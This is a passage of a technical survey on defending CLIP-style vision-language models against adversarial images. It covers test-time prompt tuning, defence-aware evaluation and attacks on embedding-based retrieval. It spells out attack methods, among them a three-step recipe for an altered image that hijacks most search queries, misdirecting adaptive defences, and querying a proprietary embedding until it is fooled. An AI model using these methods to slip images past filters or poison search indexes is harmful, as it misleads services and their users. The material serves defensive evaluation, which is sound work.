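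Several 2026 methods keep R-TPT's general design and improve the views or their weights. Kim and Um (2026), in *SS-TPT*, aim to get by with fewer copies. They score each view in two ways. Stability is high if a further mild alteration barely changes the predicted probabilities, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suitability is high if the view's embedding lies close to those of the other views. After scaling both scores to between 0 and 1, SS-TPT combines them as

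Z = 0.4 × suitability + 0.6 × stability

and weights each view in proportion to exp(Z / 0.25). A view with a Z of 1 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one with a Z of 0.

SS-TPT also restores the agreement term that R-TPT dropped, but compares each view with a weighted average of the others, in which an attacked original image has little weight. On ten datasets with ResNet-50, under defence-unaware PGD-7 at 1/255, robust accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.5% without the agreement term and 42.0% without the weights in the final prediction.

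With 15 altered copies of each image, R-TPT reached 40.4% in the same test. With only one copy, SS-TPT scored 25.8% and R-TPT 10.1%. But R-TPT nearly matches SS-TPT when it uses 63 copies. On Caltech101 it scored 79.8%, against 81.0% for SS-TPT with 15, so the main benefit of the better weights is speed.

Random alterations can also destroy the small details that distinguish two breeds of cat or two car models. Hai, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, protect these details with attention maps, which estimate how much each patch of the image contributes to CLIP's answer. The usual method of computing such maps gives scattered peaks under attack, so the team multiplies each patch's internal embedding by its gradient instead and uses only the last two layers. Their method, A-TPT, then mixes two versions of the image:

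view = (1 − λ) × mildly altered copy + λ × heavily altered copy

with a different λ for patches with high attention, chosen to protect them. In the final average, views with smooth attention maps count for more than views with fragmented ones.

The next table gives average accuracy (%) over eight datasets under defence-unaware PGD-100 at 4/255.

| Method | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, robust |
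|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.4 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 0.0 |
| Simple average over views | 58.4 | 31.9 | 51.9 | 34.3 |
| R-TPT | 61.1 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 35.3 |
| A-TPT | 63.0 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 40.3 |

(Sheng's team reports 41.2% for R-TPT on ViT-B/16, but their column for aircraft models repeats clean accuracy as robust accuracy, even for undefended CLIP.)

A-TPT's gain depends on the new attention maps. On ViT-B/16, protecting details and weighting views raised robust accuracy only from 31.8% to 32.3% with the usual maps. With the new maps, robust accuracy reached 45.7%.

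### Matching views to several prompts

*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RITA, which tunes four prompts per class instead of one. RITA matches the 64 views to each class's prompts by optimal transport, as COLA does, and picks the class with the lowest total transport cost. It also caches confident views from earlier images under the class that CLIP assigned to them, and compares each new image with these views.

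Simple averaging does almost as well as RITA. On eight datasets with ViT-B/16, under defence-unaware PGD-7 at 1/255, robust accuracy was 52.7% for RITA, 51.6% for a simple average and 50.5% for R-TPT. At 4/255, the figures were 35.0%, 33.8% and 33.1%. The simple average beat R-TPT here but lost to it in Sheng's tests. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 61.1% instead of 58.4%, perhaps because Zhu's version uses the richer class descriptions that a language model wrote for RITA.

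The paper makes RITA's effect on clean accuracy look larger than it is. RITA scored 62.0% on clean images, and the paper lists plain CLIP at 53.2%. But that baseline matches Sheng's ResNet-50 results on every dataset, and Sheng's figure for ViT-B/16 is 61.4%.

The cache seems to add little. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, it raised robust accuracy from 52.3% to 52.7%. On the eight datasets, the ablation shows a rise from 49.4% to 55.0%, but the main results give 49.7% for the complete method.

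### Prompts inside the image encoder

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, insert learnable vectors into the image encoder as well, alongside the image's patches. These vectors change the image embedding, so tuning them can reverse part of the attack's displacement. TAPT doesn't start from scratch for each image. Its initial prompts come from adversarial training on labelled ImageNet images. For each new image, it takes one gradient step to minimise

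H(p̄) + ½ D_robust + ½ D_clean

The first term is TPT's original objective. Each D compares the mean and variance of each layer's image features over the selected views with values precomputed on ImageNet. For D_robust, these values come from an encoder with adversarially trained prompts, and for D_clean, from one with ordinarily trained prompts. The assumption is that an attack distorts these statistics, so restoring them should also restore the embedding.

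On ViT-B/16 and 11 datasets, the initial prompts alone gave 22.7% robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 1/255, and TAPT raised this to 48.1%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, TAPT raised accuracy from 17.2% to 53.8%. AutoAttack was more effective than PGD-100 against the initial prompts but less effective against TAPT. This suggests that the attacker knew the initial prompts but did not account for the tuning.

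TAPT also shows the risk of letting a defence learn from earlier images. Resetting the prompts after every 32 images instead of after each one raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.9% to 51.6%, but never resetting them cut it to 0.5%. An attacker who can submit many images could exploit this, so TAPT recommends resetting after every image. RITA's cache could be poisoned in a similar way, since CLIP is often very confident about attacked images.

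*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TAPT's single set of prompts with five sets, called experts. A small routing network gives each expert a weight based on the image, and CLIP uses the weighted average of their prompts. Two further loss terms discourage the network from relying on a single expert and the experts from becoming alike.

The table shows robust accuracy (%) on the same 11 datasets at 1/255.

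| Method | ViT-B/16, PGD-100 | ViT-B/16, AutoAttack | ViT-B/32, PGD-100 | ViT-B/32, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 48.9 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 46.3 |
| TAPT | 48.1 | 53.8 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| TAME | 51.6 | 54.1 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

Much of TAME's lead over TAPT comes from ImageNet, the dataset both methods used to train their initial prompts. On ViT-B/16 under PGD, TAME leads by 11.7 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.6 points on the other ten datasets. Under AutoAttack, TAPT is slightly ahead on those ten. TAME also uses 256 views per image, while the TAPT figures it is compared with match those in the earlier paper, which used 64.

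An ablation on ImageNet supports restoring the image features. The untuned experts scored 25.3%. Lowering the entropy alone raised this to 30.5%, matching the feature statistics alone raised it to 57.6%, and doing both raised it to 61.7%. The method still weakens quickly as attacks get stronger. Average robust accuracy fell from 51.6% at an attack strength of 1/255 to 18.3% at 4/255. Using four tuning steps instead of one raised the 4/255 result to 28.8%.

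### Running times

Prompt tuning is slow for two reasons. First, every image needs dozens of passes through the image encoder, one for each view. Second, each tuned prompt requires new embeddings for every class, plus a gradient computation through the text encoder, and this work grows with the number of classes. Without tuning, CLIP can embed the class texts once and reuse them for all images.

The *ATAC* paper reports the starkest difference in running time. For 1,000 images on one RTX A6000 graphics card, plain CLIP took 3.63 seconds, ATAC 18.41, TTC 20.67 and R-TPT 916.33. R-TPT took about 250 times as long as plain CLIP and 50 times as long as ATAC.

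In other measurements, R-TPT's time is much closer to plain CLIP's, as the next table shows. The times for TAPT and TAME exclude CLIP's own.

| Method | Views | Seconds per image | Graphics card | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 1 | 0.43 | A100 | Kim and Um |
| TTC | 1 | 0.49 | A100 | Kim and Um |
| SS-TPT | 16 | 0.74 | A100 | Kim and Um |
| R-TPT | 64 | 1.67 | A100 | Kim and Um |
| R-TPT | 64 | 0.58 | RTX 3090 | Sheng and colleagues |
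| R-TPT | 16 | 0.20 | RTX 3090 | Sheng and colleagues |
| A-TPT | 64 | 2.71 | RTX 4090 | Hai and colleagues |
| A-TPT | 16 | 0.53 | RTX 4090 | Hai and colleagues |
| TAPT | 64 | 0.17 | A100 | Wang and colleagues |
| TAME | 256 | 0.17 | H200 | Wang and colleagues |

Kim and Um ran one image at a time, and plain CLIP took 0.43 seconds per image, over 100 times as long as in the *ATAC* test. Most of that time must be overhead, such as loading the image, which makes the methods look closer in speed than they are. R-TPT adds 1.24 seconds to plain CLIP's time, and TTC adds 0.06. A simple average over 64 views adds 0.95 seconds, so on Caltech101, which has about a hundred classes, preparing and encoding the views takes longer than tuning the prompts.

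Using fewer views saves time, but reports differ on how much it reduces robustness. Sheng's team found that going from 64 views to 16 lowered R-TPT's robust accuracy on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, from 41.0% to 40.0%. In Kim and Um's tests on Caltech101, the same change lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points. A-TPT lost less than one point on OxfordPets.

### When prompt tuning is worth it

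Against attackers unaware of the defence, correcting the embedding is usually faster and more accurate than tuning the prompts, as the results for ATAC and DBD showed. Prompt tuning makes more sense when an operator also wants better accuracy on clean images that differ from CLIP's training data, has a short list of classes and can wait up to a second or two for each answer. It might suit medical or industrial inspection of a few hundred images a day, but it would not suit moderating millions of uploads.

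A gate can reduce the average computing time. If it sends 5% of images to R-TPT, the average extra time on the RTX A6000 is about 46 milliseconds per image, which is still more than ATAC takes per image when it runs on all of them. The tuning then can't improve clean accuracy on the other 95%.

Before adopting prompt tuning, an operator should test a simple average over the same views, with the same class descriptions. This average gives most of the accuracy gain from tuning, even on adversarially fine-tuned encoders. Zhu and colleagues tested a FARE encoder at 1/255 on eight datasets and measured an average robust accuracy of 23.3% for the encoder alone, 39.9% with a simple average, 40.0% with R-TPT and 41.0% with RITA.

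All these methods depend on the attack failing in some views. If it survives in most of them, for instance as a conspicuous patch that few crops remove, CLIP will assign those views to the same wrong class and the tuning will increase its confidence in that class. Kim and Um acknowledge that corrupted views could receive high scores in SS-TPT if they cluster together. Adjusting the text prompts also leaves the attacked image's embedding unchanged, so R-TPT and its text-only successors cannot protect other applications that use the same embedding.

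## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far were measured on images that attackers designed to fool plain CLIP. When researchers let the attacker target the whole system, most of the defences they tested lost most of their protection. ATAC's average accuracy, for example, fell from about 77% to 7%. Such tests are hard to run well. Many steps in an adaptive defence disrupt the attacker's search without making the system more robust, so a badly built attack can fail and make a weak defence look strong.

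### Misleading gradients

PGD depends on the gradient of the loss, so it works only if the gradient accurately describes how the system responds to small changes. Croce and colleagues list several ways a defence can make the gradient unreliable, a problem known as obfuscated gradients.

The simplest case is rounding, which DBD uses to reduce some copies of the image from 256 brightness levels to eight. Raising a pixel value from 100 to 101 usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change would alter the output. A gate causes the same problem because its output is the same everywhere below the threshold.

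The standard remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the tester runs the real step to compute the system's answer but uses a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. For rounding, the stand-in is usually the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For a gate, it can be a steep curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold.

Random noise causes a different problem, because the gradient changes with every draw. Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over K draws:

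average gradient = (1/K) Σₖ ∇L(g(x + δ, rₖ), y)

where g is the whole system and rₖ is the k-th set of random numbers. The random part of the gradient shrinks with the square root of K, so 16 draws cut it to a quarter. The attacker needs to know how the defence generates its noise, but not which noise it will draw next.

Both remedies have limits when the defence is an optimisation with several steps, such as TTC's counterattack. As the number of steps grows, gradients can vanish or explode on the way through the loop, and the identity function becomes a poorer approximation of it. Croce's team therefore also used attacks that need no gradients from the defence. One prepares images on the underlying model and then tries them on the defended one. Another, RayS, uses only the class that the system returns.

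### Nine earlier defences

In 2022, before the current CLIP defences appeared, Croce and colleagues used these methods to retest nine adaptive defences for ordinary image classifiers. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except for the layer-by-layer defence, which they tested at 2/255. The last column compares each defence's running time with that of the underlying model.

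| What the defence does | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | Underlying model (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects activations layer by layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Perturbs the image against all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Perturbs the image to reinforce the model's answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
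| Purifies the image with a self-supervised objective | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purifies the image in a single gradient step | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Purifies the image with an auxiliary network | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Purifies the image using a set of other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Purifies the image with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Every original paper overestimated its defence's robustness, by 5 to 52 points. Five of the defences started from a model that was already robust. Four of these made the model less robust, and the fifth made no difference. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness and raised it to only between 4% and 34%, far below what adversarial training alone achieves.

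Some of these methods are closely related to adaptive defences for CLIP, although the results don't prove that such defences must fail. Xing and colleagues say the method most similar to TTC is the defence that perturbs the image against all classes. That defence lowered its model's robust accuracy from 63% to 61%.

The re-test of the differential-equation defence also shows that a respected attack can overstate a defence's robustness. When the team ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and tested the defence on the resulting images, the defence scored 60.9%, seven points better than the model alone. But AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no successful change or if the model already misclassified the image. The underlying model resisted more than half of the attacks, so most of the transferred images were clean. A version of PGD that attacked every image and continued after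 the first misclassification lowered the defence's score to 52.2%.

### Defence-aware tests on CLIP

In the TTC paper, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about a test-time defence may be able to bypass it. In an appendix, they describe an attack that computes the classification loss after the counterattack instead of before it, and uses a single step to approximate the defender's whole search. They do not report accuracy under this attack.

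*ATAC* tests both TTC and its own method against an attacker who knows the defence. For ATAC, the attacker knows the views, the threshold and the size of the correction. In one test, the attacker triggers the correction and misdirects it, so that it moves the embedding to a wrong class. In the other, the attacker tries to fool plain CLIP without triggering the correction. Each attack took ten steps at 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy (%). For TTC, the last column shows the more damaging of two similar tests.

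| Dataset | ATAC, unaware attacker | ATAC, correction misdirected | ATAC, gate kept closed | TTC, unaware attacker | TTC, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27 | 5.83 | 11.25 | 9.06 | 0.83 |
| Caltech256 | 90.86 | 15.83 | 47.50 | 27.25 | 4.58 |
| OxfordPets | 87.46 | 10.83 | 45.83 | 24.64 | 0.00 |
| StanfordCars | 70.80 | 4.17 | 18.33 | 12.84 | 0.00 |
| EuroSAT | 66.57 | 6.25 | 9.17 | 13.57 | 0.83 |
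| DTD | 76.06 | 3.33 | 15.42 | 11.40 | 0.42 |
| Published average | 76.67 | 7.21 | 24.25 | 16.46 | 1.28 |

(The published averages for ATAC are slightly off. The figures for the six datasets average 79.7%, 7.7% and 24.6%.)

The paper describes ATAC's remaining accuracy as nontrivial robustness, which is generous. Its 6% on EuroSAT is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Ten steps is also short for an attack, and a real attacker could try both strategies on each image and keep whichever works. The samples seem to have been small, since every defence-aware figure is a multiple of 1/240, but a larger sample would hardly change a drop of 70 points.

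Keeping the gate closed was harder for the attacker than misdirecting the correction. *ATAC* suggests that this is because raising the loss pushes the embedding a long way, and a large push tends to make the views shift together, which opens the gate. The gate therefore restricts the attacker somewhat, but that is little help if the attacker can exploit an open gate just as easily.

Liu and colleagues tested DBD on Caltech101 using both BPDA and EoT. On ResNet-50 at 1/255, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% against an unaware attacker to 50.8%. On ViT-B/16 at 4/255, it fell from 99.4% to 1.3%. So DBD keeps some protection against the weakest attacks, though less than a fixed defence does. In the same paper's main comparison, an encoder trained with the fixed defence TeCoA scored 64.1% on Caltech101 with ResNet-50 at 1/255, apparently under a direct attack. However, its clean accuracy was lower,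 at 78.2% compared with 90.1% for DBD.

Liu's team argues that attacks on DBD remain detectable. About 81% of the attacked images at 4/255 still scored above the gate's threshold, so an operator could reject them instead of correcting them. But the other 19% would pass, nearly all with wrong answers. An attacker who expected rejection would also try to lower the score, which this attack did not do.

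The results for TAPT look much better, but they come from weaker tests. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 50.1% over 11 datasets under one defence-aware attack and 46.3% under another, close to TAPT's 48.1% under ordinary PGD. The first attack only varies the image while searching, so that the result might survive TAPT's changes to the prompts. It left accuracy higher than ordinary PGD did, so it cannot have been the strongest attack available. The second adds TAPT's feature-matching loss to the attacker's objective but doesn't appear to follow the gradient through the prompt update. Wang and colleagues present its slow convergence as a difficulty for the attacker, but it could equally mean that the attack needed more steps. The 46.3% is therefore only an upper limit on TAPT's accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence, though some of its robustness may well survive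 a stronger test because it starts from adversarially trained prompts.

The broadest evidence comes from *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026). Six recent defences failed its basic defence-aware attacks. All six use a measured difference between clean and attacked images to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD ("Manipulating Assumed Difference"), alters that measurement. It markedly reduced the robustness of several defences across 13 datasets.

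CLIP-MAD does this without computing gradients through the whole defence. That weakens the claim in *ATAC* that the attacker's extra computing time is a benefit. An attack on ATAC took 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC, and neither delay would deter anyone who wants to get a particular image past a filter.

The argument about measurements also applies to most of the gates described earlier, including those based on drift under noise. These gates work because PGD attacks on plain CLIP happen to leave embeddings in unstable places, but nothing forces an attacker to leave them there. The drift signal that Malik and colleagues use already fades in adversarially trained encoders, so an image can fool a model without producing that signal. Defences such as AOM and R-TPT have no gate to evade, but an attacker can still optimise against their average over noisy or altered copies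 of the image.

### Traces of the true label

Readers can spot some signs of an inadequate test from the published results alone. The clearest is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, as with ATAC on Country211 (65.55% on attacked images, 16.45% on clean ones).

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how PGD's push gives away the true label. If f is the image embedding and pₖ is the probability of class k, whose text embedding is tₖ, then, ignoring the rescaling of f to length 1,

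∇L = (Σₖ pₖ tₖ − t_y) / T

where y is the true class and T is CLIP's temperature. Once a wrong class w has nearly all the probability, this becomes (t_w − t_y) / T. The attack then pushes the embedding away from the true text and towards the wrong one, and a defence that reverses the push moves it towards the true text.

Suppose CLIP misclassifies a photograph of a cat before any attack, with cosines of 0.25 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". PGD changes them to 0.15 and 0.37. A correction that exactly undoes the attack restores the original cosines, so CLIP still classifies the image as a dog. A correction that goes 1.5 times as far gives 0.30 and 0.22, so CLIP classifies it as a cat. The larger correction fixes CLIP's original mistake because the attacker used the correct label to choose which cosine to lower.

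Liu and colleagues measured this effect on ViT-B/16 at 4/255. Of the images that CLIP misclassified before the attack, DBD classified 84.6% to 95.8% correctly after it, depending on the dataset. They present this as an ability to correct errors, and it does show that DBD finds the direction of the attack's push. But an operator would never benefit from it, since attackers don't need to attack images that the model already misclassifies.

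Their tests on Caltech101 also show that DBD's score depends on the labels the attack uses, not on the exact loss. When the attack used true labels, DBD scored 99.4% under the cross-entropy loss and 99.8% under a margin loss, both above CLIP's clean accuracy of 94.2%. When it used CLIP's own predictions as labels, the scores were 94.1% and 94.2%, so the entire excess over clean accuracy had come from the true labels.

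Even this version leaves a trace, though only of CLIP's original answer, which is usually right. A targeted attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class, doesn't use the true label. One such attack cut ATAC's average accuracy over six datasets to 35.44% without using any knowledge of the defence. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 18.0% on CIFAR-100, but only from 98.3% to 88.2% on STL10, which has ten broad classes. Testers can run targeted attacks with standard software, so they have little reason to leave them out.

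### Larger budgets and flat curves

An attacker with a larger budget can make any change that a smaller budget allows, so robust accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy does rise, the attack at the larger budget has missed changes that succeeded at the smaller one.

*ATAC* raises the attack budget from 4/255 to 127.5/255 to test whether a stronger push makes the right direction easier to find. The defence's average accuracy rose from 81.36% to 88.74%, which supports that explanation. The result also shows how far ordinary PGD is from the worst case. A budget of 127.5/255 is half the pixel range, so an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No defence could then do better than guessing, which gives about 4% accuracy on these six datasets if the classes are equally common.

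A curve that stays flat as the budget grows, such as ReACT-CLIP's, deserves the same suspicion. Malik and colleagues present the wide range of budgets as a main strength of the method, and it may well be one against attackers who don't know about the defence. But an attacker who knows about it could use a larger budget to hide the drift or misdirect the correction instead of pushing the embedding further from its class.

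A simple check is to keep raising the budget towards 127.5/255 and see whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the attack needs more work before anyone can draw conclusions about the defence.

### What an AutoAttack score means

Many papers add AutoAttack to show that their results don't depend on PGD. This adds less than it seems to when the attack targets undefended CLIP. AutoAttack runs its component attacks in sequence, and each one gets only the images on which the earlier ones failed. The first component succeeds on almost every image against that model, so the others run on very few.

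Liu and colleagues ran the components separately and together, which makes this visible. The table shows DBD's average robust accuracy (%) over six datasets at a threshold of 0.6, with attacks on plain CLIP. APGD-CE is a self-tuning version of PGD, and Square is a gradient-free attack.

| Model | Complete AutoAttack | APGD-CE alone | Square alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 57.3 |
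| ViT-B/32 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 |

The full AutoAttack gave the same result as APGD-CE alone for all three models. Square was the weakest of the three attacks against plain CLIP, leaving it with 8.4% accuracy on ViT-B/16, but it did the most damage to DBD. An attack's success against plain CLIP is therefore a poor predictor of its success against the defended system.

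AutoAttack returns misclassified images unchanged, so it adds nothing to them that could reveal the true label. This probably explains why the margin by which DBD and ATAC exceed clean accuracy nearly disappears under AutoAttack.

### How much secrecy is worth

Liu and colleagues defend the weaker test as realistic because companies usually deploy their defences privately. They are right about one type of threat, an attacker who prepares a large batch of images against public CLIP and sends them to many services without any particular defence in mind. Results against an unaware attacker are the relevant ones in that case.

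If a service keeps its defence secret, an attack can also fail because the attacker guessed wrong. Plain CLIP still correctly classified 84.3% of the images that defeated DBD at 1/255, and 81.1% at 4/255, so an attacker who prepared for DBD would mostly fail against a service with no defence. The attacker could instead optimise against several likely systems at once, which is harder but feasible when the candidates are a few published methods with public code.

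An attacker may not need to know the defence to weaken it. In the 2022 re-tests, the defence that reinforces the model's own answer fell from a reported 79.2% to 66.6% under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class. Anyone who can submit images and observe the results has that much access, for example by uploading images to a moderation system and checking which are accepted or removed. Operators can slow such attacks by limiting submissions or delaying responses, which may protect them better than hiding the algorithm.

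Accuracy against attackers who don't know about the defence is therefore a fair estimate of protection against bulk attacks, at least until attackers adapt. But it is a poor basis for decisions about systems where one successful image does serious harm or the same person can keep trying.

### Certified guarantees

Testing can only show that particular attacks failed. A certified guarantee proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever the attacker knows. The best-known method that works with large models is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). The system classifies many copies of the image with Gaussian noise and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

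R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.13. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it applies to CLIP without retraining.

The difficulty is that R is too small. It measures the length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²), not the largest change to a single value. Changing all 150,528 values of a CLIP input by 1/255, the smallest budget used in this field, produces a length of 1.52. The system must also estimate p from a sample, so even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, R is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Covering the 1/255 budget would therefore require a σ of at least 0.4, or about 100 brightness levels, and noise that strong hides most of what CLIP needs. At AOM's noise level of 0.1, the guarantee covers a one-level change to about 6% of the values.

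It is also slow, taking about six minutes per image for 100,000 copies at the speed that *ATAC* measured for plain CLIP. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right.

The smoothing theorem doesn't cover AOM or ReACT-CLIP, although both also average over Gaussian noise. The theorem requires a vote among noisy copies at a fixed noise level. AOM moves the embedding past the average, and ReACT-CLIP sets the noise level separately for each image, so an attacker can influence it. For now, certification suits offline checks of a few important images against very small changes, where the operator has the time and an encoder that tolerates noise.

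### A test procedure

An operator can combine these checks into one test, in the following order.

1. **Define the attacker.** Write down what the attacker knows, how many images they can submit, what they see in return and how much they may change. Include an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers.
2. **Freeze the defence.** Choose the threshold, noise level and correction strength on separate data, then use the same settings for every attack and budget.
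3. **Measure the baselines.** Record clean accuracy with and without the defence, and plain CLIP's accuracy under attack. Use the same images throughout. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points.
4. **Run the unaware attacks.** Use several budgets, including small ones, and add targeted attacks and attacks that stop at the first wrong answer. Report results for all images and for those that CLIP classified correctly when clean.
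5. **Attack the whole system with gradients.** Replace each step that blocks the gradient with a smooth stand-in, and average over random draws until more draws make no difference.
6. **Attack the gate from both sides.** Try to keep it closed, and try to misdirect the correction when it opens. If the system rejects flagged images, include that rule in the attack.
7. **Attack without gradients.** Use only the answers that the system returns. If this does more damage than step 5, the gradients were misleading, and step 5 needs repairing.
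8. **Check that the attacks are strong enough.** Add steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. Then raise the budget until accuracy reaches the level of guessing.
9. **Take the worst result for each image.** Count an image as robust only if the complete system classifies it correctly under every attack at that budget. An average over attacks would hide the ones that work.
10. **Compare with a fixed defence.** Attack an adversarially fine-tuned encoder directly, with the same images and budgets, and compare clean accuracy and running time too. If the adaptive defence builds on such an encoder, check that it does not make the encoder weaker.
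11. **Publish the conditions with the figure.** State the attacker, budget, model and date, and repeat the test after any change to the encoder or the defence, and whenever a new attack on a similar defence appears.

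## Protecting retrieval systems that search by embedding

A classifier compares each image with a fixed list of class texts. A retrieval system stores the embeddings of many items, such as product photos, and returns the items closest to a user's text or image query. A misleading image sent to a classifier produces one wrong answer, but a misleading image in a search index can appear in the results for anyone who sends a nearby query until it is removed.

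Retrieval systems have no fixed classes, so defences that rely on class probabilities, such as prompt tuning, do not apply directly. But the system encodes each item in its index once, before anyone searches for it, so the operator has time for slower checks. The operator can also compare an item with the rest of the collection and count how many unrelated queries it matches.

### Why some items answer too many queries

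A hub is an item whose embedding is among the nearest neighbours of very many unrelated queries. Hubs arise even without an attack, because high-dimensional spaces favour items near the centre. For a query x and an item y, with positions measured from the centre of the collection,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

With hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero. If most vectors lie at a distance R from the centre, two unrelated ones are about 1.41R apart, but an item at the centre is only R from each of them. In two dimensions, by contrast, many vectors have neighbours in a similar direction that are closer to them than the centre is.

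Real collections contain almost nothing in this central region, so an attacker can use it. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted malicious vectors into this region of text-embedding databases. When these vectors made up about 1% of a database, they appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results. Placing them at the centre of each topic cluster raised this to about 80%.

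### One altered image against 25,000 queries

An attacker who can only upload pictures has to reach the centre by changing pixels. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested this on 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, with 25,000 captions as queries:

1. Embed 100 random captions, rescale each embedding to length 1 and average them.
2. Take any image and run PGD for 1,000 steps at a budget of 16/255, raising the image's cosine similarity to that average.
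3. Add the altered image to the collection.

The main tests used ImageBind, a model that places images, text, sound and other kinds of data in one space. A single altered image ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 queries, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. The share of queries with a correct image in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. Correct images mostly stayed in the top ten, since one hub occupies only one place in the results. When the perturbation was limited to 8/255, the altered image still ranked first for 62.8% of queries.

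The geometry of the embedding space explains how one altered image can match many queries. If random pairs of captions have an average cosine of c, a vector pointing at the centre of all the captions has an average cosine of √c with them. For ImageBind's captions, c is 0.219, so √c is 0.47, close to the 0.45 that Zhang and colleagues measured. A genuine image has an average cosine of only 0.31 with its own caption, partly because of the modality gap. The altered images reached 0.39 with captions in general, so they matched a typical query better than the right image did.

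Image-to-image search is harder to attack because genuine matches are closer together within one modality than across two. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, but in the top ten for 87.7%.

The attacker doesn't always need the target's weights. Hubs prepared on other models ranked first for 76.9% of caption queries on ImageBind when those models included a close relative of ImageBind, but for under 1% when the target had a different architecture from the models used to prepare them. On an image search application from the database company Pinecone, which uses its own version of CLIP, the hub reached the top five for 31.7% of queries.

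### Why a standard correction fails

Querybank normalisation (QB-Norm), a common correction for natural hubs, lowers the score of any item that matches too many queries. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and lists the items that come top for at least one of them. When the best match for a new query is on that list, QB-Norm replaces each item's cosine s with

exp(βs) / Σᵢ exp(βpᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the item's cosines with the bank queries most similar to it, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose β is 10 and the sum covers ten bank queries. A hub with a cosine of 0.40 to the new query and to all ten bank queries scores 0.1. The right image, with a cosine of 0.31 to the new query and 0.05 to the others, scores 1.35 and moves ahead.

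QB-Norm stops a hub that targets all queries, but not one that targets queries about a single concept. The table shows how often the hub ranked first in the results for the queries it targeted. The attacker did not take QB-Norm into account.

| Target of the hub | Without QB-Norm (%) | With QB-Norm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Captions containing a chosen word | 28.6 | 22.9 |
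| A cluster of captions with related meanings | 100.0 | 95.3 |

QB-Norm is a fixed geometric correction based on the assumption that a harmful item must be close to nearly everything, so an attacker can avoid it by choosing a narrower target. A hub for one concept matches few of the typical queries in the query bank, so QB-Norm hardly lowers its score.

A larger query bank might cover more concepts, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a representative one could need millions or billions of queries. The operator also has to recompute the corrections whenever the collection changes. If the operator does this only periodically, each new hub stays uncorrected until the next update.

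### Matching an image to unrelated content

An attacker can also alter an item so that its embedding aligns with a chosen text or sound. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) calls the result an adversarial illusion. In ImageBind, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range raised images' average cosine similarity with an unrelated text to 0.57, compared with 0.29 for genuine pairs. ImageBind then assigned 93% of the images to the class the attacker chose, and AudioCLIP, a model for images, text and sound, assigned 90%. At a limit of 16/255, both figures were 100%.

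Because the attack targets the embedding, the attacker doesn't need to know which applications will use that embedding. Illusions made against ImageBind also misled an image generator that the attacker had not accounted for. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, a separate classifier recognised the attacker's target in 64% of the generated images.

Amazon's Titan embedding is proprietary, so the researchers prepared images on open models and then refined them by querying Titan about 18,000 times per image. This fooled Titan on 42% of 50 images with a perturbation bound of 16/255, at a cost of about a dollar per image.

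Zhang and colleagues discuss four countermeasures:

- **JPEG compression** cut the attack's success from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When the attacker included a smooth approximation of JPEG in the search, success rose to 88% and 94%.
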